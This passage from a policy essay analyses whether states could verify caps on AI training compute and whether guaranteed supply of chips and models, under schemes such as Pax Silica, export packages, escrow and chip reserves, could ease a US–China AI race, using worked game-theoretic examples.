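Here *λ* is the chance that a secret programme succeeds before the other side can react, *τ* is the chance of catching it if it has not yet succeeded, and *S* is the value of the agreement, which the cheat loses either way. *G* is the gain from the new weapon and *k* the cost of trying to build it. With *k* at 1, the condition gives these results:

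| | *λ* | *G* | *S* | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A weapon that takes time to build | 10% | 100 | 30 | 22% |
| A quicker one | 20% | 100 | 30 | 54% |
| A quick and more decisive one | 20% | 150 | 30 | 96% |
| The same, but both sides value the agreement more | 20% | 150 | 60 | 35% |

Suppose that any inspection good enough to catch more than 40 percent of violations would also reveal enough to tempt the inspecting state to attack. The two states could then agree only in the first and last cases. If espionage alone caught 22 percent of violations, the slow weapon would need no inspections, which was roughly the situation with battleships.

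Between the wars, only inspectors could have enforced limits on armies and aircraft, because factories that made airliners could soon make bombers. Britain refused inspections. The Admiralty warned that inspectors would discover how low its stocks had fallen, and ministers worried that France would then stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it. In Iraq in the 1990s, inspectors needed to see Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that hid his weapons programmes, but he lived in the palaces and the office also protected him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while it was trying to overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman conclude that he obstructed inspections to protect himself, and that the US government mistook this for proof that he still had weapons.

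Better inspection methods can sometimes solve the problem. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to ban land-based intermediate-range missiles, which were small and mobile enough to escape detection by satellites. The first American proposal, for inspections "anytime, anywhere", alarmed the CIA as well as Moscow. Engineers then designed a sensor for the gate of one Soviet factory that could detect whether a departing missile was a banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Both sides accepted limited inspections and signed the treaty in 1987.

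### The case that a cap on training could be checked

A large data centre is at least as hard to hide as a battleship, since it needs its own power lines and cooling plant and takes many months to build, but outside observers can't see what it is computing. Satellites could therefore help verify a limit on buildings or electricity, while verifying a limit on training runs would require some access to the chips.

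A treaty could cap training at 10^26 operations per model, a threshold used in a 2023 American executive order. Training a model to that limit would take 2.9 million chip-days on H200s running at 40 percent of their rated speed. A state with 100,000 chips could finish in a month, drawing 70 megawatts excluding cooling. With 10,000 chips, it would need nearly ten months but only 7 megawatts, no more than some factories use. Small clusters are easy to hide, but they take so long to train a model that inspectors would have time to find them.

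Inspectors could also track the chips themselves, because so few companies can make them. If governments registered each advanced chip when it left the factory, inspectors would know how many to look for. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips should regularly record a fingerprint of the model they were training. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the owner would rerun short pieces of the training on computers that both sides trusted, to show that the records were genuine. If 10,000 of 600,000 registered chips were working on a forbidden run, a sample of 200 would include at least one of them 97 percent of the time. Like the sensor at the Soviet factory gate, this method is meant to detect violations while revealing little else.

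Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI could also help states monitor arms control agreements, though each side would have to trust the monitoring system.

### The case that it could not

Vaynman and Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are too alike and too intertwined to inspect safely. They expect that checking a limit on the most capable models would mean disclosing their algorithms, training data and intended uses. They therefore reject the popular idea of an "IAEA for AI". Nuclear inspectors can visit a power station and learn almost nothing about a country's tanks or aircraft, but inspectors at a data centre might learn about the country's military uses of AI as well as its civilian ones.

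A cap on every large training run would avoid part of this objection, because inspectors would not have to determine what a model was for. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar possibility for the 1930s, when the powers could have banned all motor vehicles so that nobody had to tell civilian ones from military ones. That would have been an absurd sacrifice. The sacrifice for AI would be smaller, since hospitals and companies could keep using existing models, but they would give up whatever benefits larger ones might bring.

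Inspections would still put secrets at risk. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 2 terabytes and fits on a portable drive, so a dishonest inspector could steal the model that the state was competing to build. Inspectors would also see the power and cooling systems that a saboteur would want to attack.

Unregistered chips are an even more basic problem. The Center for a New American Security thinks smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024. If those were all H200s in one place, they could finish the run described above in three weeks. Better algorithms would also weaken the cap. If they halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, 10,000 chips that took ten months to train a model could train an equally capable one in about ten weeks two years later. Shavit's scheme has also never been tested against a government determined to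 defeat it.

States could probably check a limit on very large data centres now, and a limit on declared training runs if they first rebuilt the chip supply to make checking possible. They could not check a limit on how capable a model is. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. States disagreed about relative strength even when measuring warships. In 1921, Japan claimed its fleet was 70.5 percent as strong as the American one, while Hughes, who also counted unfinished ships, put the figure at about 60 percent.

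Vaynman and Volpe want the leading states and companies to form a cartel that makes military AI recognisable, for instance through distinct hardware or watermarks. Governments would not limit AI itself, but could later limit the weapons that use it. Companies might join to keep access to government contracts, but a state that wanted a secret advantage would have a strong incentive to leave the watermark off.

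### What AI lacks

States might reject a cap on AI even if they could verify compliance. In 1922, distance let each naval power feel safe in its own waters, but a cyberweapon can cross the Pacific in a fraction of a second. In 1972, both sides already had enough missiles to deter an attack. Whether a state could likewise have enough AI depends on how decisive a lead would be, which is disputed. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons will still protect the country in second place, the United States and China could each tolerate rough equality, or even a modest deficit. If a few months' lead could disarm a rival, they are closer to the third row of the table, where only nearly perfect detection would be enough.

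The fourth row gives the most reason for hope, because an agreement is worth more to both governments if they fear losing control of AI. Countries that limited battleships did not have this motive, since a battleship could not escape its navy's control. So far Trump and Xi have agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents but not on any limits.

Any cap would also push competition elsewhere, as the earlier ones pushed it into cruisers and warheads. Developers who could not train larger models would run more copies of existing ones, let them work longer on each problem and look for better algorithms. Some of this might be safer than training larger and larger models, but it would be harder to monitor.

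Coe and Vaynman list three things that could ease the trade-off, but each helps only somewhat with AI. Better sensors can find data centres but cannot detect what is running inside them. A neutral inspector could report only whether a state was complying, provided that no intelligence agency infiltrated its staff, as the CIA did with inspectors in Iraq. Open societies are easier to monitor from outside, which helps China monitor the United States more than it helps the United States monitor China.

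States can reach agreements even when they are hostile to each other. War on the Rocks notes that states have managed arms control in tense periods as well as calm ones. According to the New Books Network's description of Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), a change of leaders or domestic unrest can create an opening. Kato gave the naval treaty such an opening because he could overrule his own admirals. Japan kept to the limits for more than a decade after his death, but fewer and fewer of its officers believed in them.

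## Could a supply guarantee defuse the AI race?

Unlike a cap on AI training, which requires states to give something up, a supply guarantee offers them chips or models. Governments could also combine the two by promising supply to states that accept a cap. Either way, the guarantee can calm a race only if a state believes it and wants supply more than a lead. Most guarantees on offer in late 2026 are hard to believe because the supplier can withdraw them almost as easily as it made them.

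### Five kinds of guarantee

| Guarantee | Who could break it | How soon the buyer would feel it |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term licences for chips | The supplier's government | Over several years, as installed chips wear out |
| Pooled computing power | The government that hosts the data centre | Within hours |
| A chip reserve on the buyer's soil | Nobody abroad, unless the chips have a remote off switch | Only when the reserve runs out |
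| Model weights in escrow | The developer's government, by forbidding the deposit | Gradually, as newer models overtake the stored one |
| Mutual dependence | A supplier willing to bear the cost of retaliation | From an evening (models) to years (chips) |

A long-term licence might let a country buy 100,000 chips a year for ten years without applying again, much as the 1975 grain agreement let the Soviet Union buy a fixed amount of wheat and corn. But under American rules, the Commerce Department can revise, suspend or revoke an export licence without notice. A licence would be worth much more if Congress protected it by law. Even if the supplier breaks its word, the buyer keeps the chips it has already installed. If a fifth of those still working wear out each year, about half will be left after three years.

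Several countries could also build a data centre together and each own a share of its computing time. A supplier that wanted to cut off one member would then have to cut off all of them. But the host government controls the building and its electricity, and part-ownership doesn't guarantee delivery, as Iran learned from its stake in the Eurodif enrichment plant. The members could reduce this risk by spreading the chips over several countries. If four hosts each held a quarter of the chips, one hostile host could take only that quarter.

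A chip reserve works differently from an oil reserve because chips aren't used up the way oil is. Suppose a country has 100,000 chips and replaces a fifth of them each year. It would need only 5,000 spare chips to cover 90 days of replacements, which would cost $150 million at $30,000 each. If it also wanted to keep doubling its computing power every year, it would need another 19,000 for those 90 days. Because stored chips lose value, the reserve should sell its oldest ones to local data centres and buy new ones. A supplier could still make the reserve useless if the chips had a remote off switch. American lawmakers have proposed chips that report their location, which is different from an off switch, but a nervous buyer would want proof that the supplier couldn't disable them.

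Under an escrow arrangement, a developer would deposit a closed model's weights (its trained parameters) with a third party, which would release them to customers if the service stopped. Software companies have long done this with source code. Thieves would want a frontier model's weights, so the holder would have to encrypt them and could divide the key among five countries, any three of which could unlock them together. No single government could then release the weights or block their release. Dubach points out in *Krugman, Fable 5, and Europe in Decline?* (2026) that customers would still depend on others for computers and updates.

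Mutual dependence can deter a supply cut-off without any promise. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* notes that American laboratories depend on suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan. Suppose Washington would gain 20 by withholding a model from the Netherlands and would lose 50 if the Dutch stopped servicing lithography machines in return. The Dutch threat would deter Washington if it thought the chance of retaliation was above 40 percent. That would be hard to achieve, because retaliating would hurt ASML, one of the Netherlands' best companies. Retaliation would also take effect more slowly than the original cut-off, since a factory can keep running for a while without ASML's engineers. Most countries don't have anything comparable to withhold.

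A careful buyer would combine several guarantees, but they may fail together. If a licence and an escrow arrangement each had an independent 30 percent chance of failing, the chance of losing both would be 9 percent, still just above the 8 percent at which the state in the earlier insurance example would build its own factories. But a single order from Washington could break both, and the second guarantee would then add much less protection.

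### What Pax Silica promises

Pax Silica is the largest attempt so far to organise allied supplies of AI inputs. The US State Department launched it in December 2025 with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026, 25 parties had signed its founding declaration and 35 had signed a looser statement on AI opportunity, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026).

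The *Pax Silica Declaration* covers nearly every input from minerals to frontier models, but on access the signatories promise only that they "will endeavor to provide" it to trusted partners. They do not define a trusted partner, name any quantities or set up a way to settle disputes. The European Commission signed for the EU on 25 June 2026 (European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026)), while the American order that had cut Europeans off from Fable was still in force. The declaration evidently hadn't provided assurance against "abrupt AI technology cutoffs", since India's technology secretary was seeking it from the United States on the same day, according to a headline that accompanied IANS' *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026).

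Ten of the participants went further on 15 November by signing the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. They agreed on what counts as sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, and proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs and the protection of technology. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the signatories took on no treaty-like legal obligations. Much of the declaration concerns keeping technology from leaking out of the group, and the signatories made no firm promise to supply it to one another.

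Signing the declaration did not spare Singapore a new restriction from the United States, which had organised it. Singapore signed on a Sunday, and the next day, as Johnson reported, BIS released the rule that requires licences for advanced chips going there and to four other countries.

The funding is uncertain too. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that the records it examined do not show how much of this Congress has approved or the department has spent. Even if all of it went on chips at $30,000 each, it would buy about 8,300, barely enough for one modest data centre. A separate project, worth up to $50 million, would verify cargo in Panama and speed up trusted shipments.

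Washington has meanwhile considered asking for more in return. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pax Silica*, describes a draft American letter, first reported by Reuters, which would tell the 35 signatories of the AI statement that they cannot also join China's rival framework, as Kazakhstan had done. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the draft reads. This condition would work against a state that wants supply assurance, because a second supplier is its best protection against being cut off by the first. The draft also gives some support to the complaint about an "exclusive small circle" that China's Science and Technology Daily makes in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026).

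### Why allies might stay exposed

Pax Silica's more interesting critics accept its basic idea. In *Forging a Pax Silica*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that an alliance based on mutual leverage could be more dependable than one based on shared values. If an ally makes something the United States needs, a new president has a reason to keep the bargain, whatever he thinks of the ally. Leicht doubts that a Democratic administration would give away frontier AI for nothing either.

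One problem he sees with such deals is that the United States is also trying to make at home what it wants from its allies. A Dutch or Japanese company that expects American demand to collapse once American factories open will hesitate to expand. It may also refuse to share its methods, in case American companies use them to replace it. This seems right, and it shows how the aims of two countries that both want supply assurance can conflict. As the United States guards against losing foreign inputs, those inputs give less protection to the countries that make them.

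Leicht also cites reports from December 2025 that Washington had halted its technology deal with Britain to win concessions on unrelated matters. If a government uses access to AI as a bargaining chip in every other dispute, its partners have to worry that any of those disputes could disrupt their access. In May 2026, a month before the Fable order, Leicht's newsletter *Threading the Needle* warned that access to frontier AI would soon be "scarce and selective".

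Others object that the United States exempts itself from its own rules. Pablo Chavez of the Center for a New American Security told CEPA that selling H200s to China while asking partners to coordinate their export controls meant "Discipline for the coalition, carve-outs for Washington." Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reports that experts think improvised decisions about access are undermining American efforts to sell AI abroad. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* predicts a tiered system in which few foreigners get the best models and some partners get firmer assurances of continued service than others. This resembles American arms sales, whose terms allies have accepted for decades. It would give allies a dependable supply of second-best AI, which is enough for hospitals but perhaps not for cyber defence.

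### Export packages and Gulf deals

The American AI Exports Program is more commercial. Trump created it by executive order in July 2025 to sell complete packages of American chips, models, security and applications. Groups of companies submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department chose 33 groups in November and offered them priority in its export reviews.

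The programme's benefits all go to sellers. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), a chosen group may receive diplomatic support, faster licensing reviews and referrals for federal finance. The foreign buyer gets a better chance of quick delivery but no right to continued supply that it could enforce against the American government. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn that the government risks approving deals that companies would have made anyway. They want it to use the programme as a tool of foreign policy, which could mean better terms or more conditions for buyers.

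In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. A year later the department announced an agreement with Qatar to allow exports of chips worth tens of billions of dollars (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). At an assumed $40,000 a chip, $20 billion would buy 500,000 chips.

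The Gulf states have some leverage. They can offer cheap energy and large sums of money, and an American company that serves its customers from Abu Dhabi would suffer if Washington cut the site off. The Emirates also agreed in May 2025 to finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those it builds at home. This money gives the Emirates influence over Washington until it is invested, after which Washington gains influence over the Emirates because it could seize the data centres or freeze their income. The agreement also ensures that the United States gains at least as much computing power as the Emirates does, so a government that cares about relative gains can accept it.

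### What a company can promise

Microsoft made the best-known corporate pledge in April 2025, after European customers began to worry about being cut off from American services. Its president, Brad Smith, promised that the company would go to court to contest any government's order to suspend cloud services in Europe. He said Microsoft would write this promise into its contracts with European governments and the European Commission, keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland, and give European partners the legal right to use them if necessary.

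These commitments bind Microsoft once they are in a contract, which makes them firmer than anything in the Pax Silica declarations. But the company promised to fight an order, not to disobey it. A lawsuit may take months, while Anthropic had to withdraw Fable the evening it received its order. The Swiss copies would be more useful if the European partners had the staff and computers to run them. They are a form of escrow, though a cloud service needs many data centres and constant repairs as well as code.

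The Oxford Internet Institute suggests that buyers seek contracts that require continued access, make it easy to switch suppliers, provide a fallback if a service disappears and impose real penalties for failure. A penalty would discourage a company from leaving a market for commercial reasons, but it would be less effective against a government order. Contracts often excuse suppliers from obligations that have become illegal, and even a company that had to pay would usually rather do so than break American law. The fallback is the most valuable of these terms because the customer can use it without winning a lawsuit.

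Some Europeans hope to gain leverage by hosting large American data centres. Max von Thun argues that one such proposal would deepen Europe's dependence on American cloud companies. He is right if those companies continue to control the machines. A host government might still make a cut-off expensive by threatening to take over the buildings, but if it carried out the threat, nobody would service or replace the chips.

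The contracts in these arrangements bind companies, and the licences permit sales but do not require them. The American government has not bound itself to keep supplying any of these customers.

### Access in return for restraint

Other proposals would reward countries with access for limiting dangerous AI. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international agency would certify each country's rules for frontier AI, such as risk assessments before large training runs and audits of data centres. Countries without a certified system could not import advanced chips. Governments would first register each chip under a unique number, then track changes of ownership and inspect chips at random, and later add security features to the chips.

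The plan depends on control of the chip supply, and the AI supply chain is easier to control than the nuclear one. Belfield finds that each item on the international list of sensitive nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. He accepts that the case for the plan would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made huge data centres unnecessary.

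Certification is less restrictive than a cap, since a country with good rules could keep training larger models. It would probably appeal to middle powers that already intend to regulate AI and need foreign chips. It has less to offer China, which is learning to make its own chips. In a related plan for joint AI development among American allies, Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries to the last phase. The agency could also stop a country's imports, so buyers would depend on its judgement instead of on Washington. That is an improvement only if the United States cannot control the agency.

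Cullen O'Keefe's 2024 essay "Chips for Peace", named after Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, proposes that member states regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and work together to stop outsiders from undercutting them, for example by denying them chips. The shared benefits would give other countries a reason to join, and measures such as chip denial would discourage them from staying out. A government that already feared a cut-off might notice the threat of denial before the offer of benefits.

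*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways states could share the benefits of AI: sharing resources such as chips, sharing access to AI systems, and sharing the money that AI earns. Sharing access is safest for a supplier that wants to stay ahead, because it can monitor use and withdraw the service, but that control is what worries a buyer. Money is the hardest to take back once spent, but it can't buy chips that nobody will sell.

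Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022) models the incentives behind such a bargain. In the model, the leader in a technology race can share what it knows with a country that is behind if that country agrees to stop racing. Both may gain because neither has to take risks to win.

Suppose AI is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser. If both countries race, the leader has a 70 percent chance of finishing first, but because both cut corners, there is a 40 percent chance of a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. The leader can expect an average of 42 and the follower 18. If the follower stops, the leader can work safely, give the follower a share worth 25 and keep 75. Both do better than if they had raced.

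The follower might take the technology and race anyway. If the shared knowledge raised its chance of winning from 30 to 50 percent, racing would be worth 30 to it, more than the 25 it received for stopping. The leader could raise its offer above 30 and still be far better off. Or it could share the products of AI, such as medicines and software, and withhold the methods that would help a rival build a competing system.

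### An offer that separates the motives

The two hypothetical states introduced at the start, Arden and Brava, illustrate what such an offer could reveal. Each values secure access to AI inputs at 60, and an all-out effort to lead costs each of them 20. Arden values being ahead at only 5 and Brava at 80, so racing is worth 45 to Arden (60 + 5 − 20) and 120 to Brava (60 + 80 − 20). A supplier now offers both states assured access if they accept a cap on training that would keep them from taking the lead.

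If they trust the supplier completely, Arden accepts, because 60 is better than 45. Brava refuses. The supplier can now tell them apart.

This information is lost if the state doesn't trust the supplier. Suppose a state that accepts the cap gives up its own AI industry and is left with nothing if the supplier breaks its word. If there is a 70 percent chance that the supplier keeps its word, the offer is worth 0.7 × 60, or 42.

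| Chance that the supplier keeps its word | Value of accepting | Arden | Brava |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 | Accepts | Refuses |
| 80% | 48 | Accepts | Refuses |
| 70% | 42 | Refuses | Refuses |
| 50% | 30 | Refuses | Refuses |

Below 75 percent, Arden refuses as well, although it has almost no interest in leading. An observer who wrongly took its refusal as proof of ambition might respond with controls that made Arden trust the supplier even less.

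A better guarantee can restore the difference between them. If Arden had a chip reserve and an escrowed model that would still be worth 30 to it after a broken promise, it would accept the guarantee whenever it thought the supplier was more than 50 percent likely to keep its promise. The supplier would not have to become more honest for this to work.

The example also shows why the supplier should tie access to the cap. If Brava were guaranteed supply even when it raced, it would race whenever its chance of winning was above 25 percent. Under the conditional offer, if it raced and failed, it would lose the guarantee and be left with 10 (an even chance of supply, minus the cost of racing). It would then race only if its chance of winning was above about 45 percent. Even a state that wants superiority may therefore accept the cap if it thinks it would probably lose the race, so acceptance does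 not prove that a state has modest aims.

### Why the offer might fail

Chips supplied under a guarantee might strengthen a rival. A Carnegie Endowment (2024) study of Washington's debate over AI exports found that an influential group thought the risks of spreading the technology beyond a few close allies outweighed the benefits. A supplier could limit the danger by delivering in instalments. If it sent 100,000 H200s a year and the buyer broke the cap after two years, the buyer would keep only 200,000. But those could still complete the previous section's training run of 10^26 operations in about two weeks.

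Instalments also leave the buyer without a reserve. This is the hardest problem in designing a guarantee for a rival, because whatever reassures the buyer also weakens the supplier's ability to enforce the agreement. A stockpile in Shanghai would protect China from a cut-off even if China broke the agreement. The problem is milder between allies, since the United States loses little if Japan has more chips than it strictly needs. It is also milder for chips that are good at running models but poor at training them, though these can still add to capability because developers increasingly improve models by running them for longer.

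A supply guarantee may not outlast the government that made it. The Biden administration's last rule on chip exports lasted only four months. If there is a 15 percent chance that each new president ends the guarantee, it has a 72 percent chance of surviving two changes of administration, which is too low for Arden. A law would be harder to reverse than an executive decision, and a treaty harder still, but presidents have withdrawn from treaties. Mutual dependence and reserves are better suited to this problem because the buyer doesn't have to predict American elections.

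Shortages make supply promises harder to keep. Suppose a country makes 100 units of chips a year and promises 40 to foreign customers. If production falls to 70 and it keeps its promise in full, supply to its own companies falls by half, from 60 to 30. Few governments would accept that for long. If the country instead promised 40 percent of output, foreign customers would get 28 and domestic companies 42, so both would lose 30 percent. This promise would be less reassuring than a fixed quantity but easier to believe. American policy on the H200 puts American orders first rather than sharing shortages, and it would have to change before such a guarantee meant much.

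Guaranteed supply also does little about the fear of a rival's lead. A promise from TSMC to deliver chips on time will not reassure a government that expects China to build a decisive cyberweapon. But suppose that of the 80 Brava would gain from leading, 70 is relief at not being behind and 10 is the pleasure of being first. If its rival accepted the same cap, Brava would get the relief without racing. The offer would then be worth 60 + 70 = 130, compared with 120 for racing, so Brava would accept it.

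In that case Brava accepts because the rival is capped, and would have refused the chips alone. Brava would also have to be confident that the rival was complying. If it put the chance of compliance at *v*, accepting would be worth 60 + 70*v*, which is better than racing only if *v* is above 86 percent. A supply guarantee is therefore most useful to the United States and China as part of an agreement that inspectors can check, which they do not yet have. A middle power that never expected to lead could accept a guarantee without waiting for that agreement, if it trusted the supplier or had stored enough to manage without the supplier.
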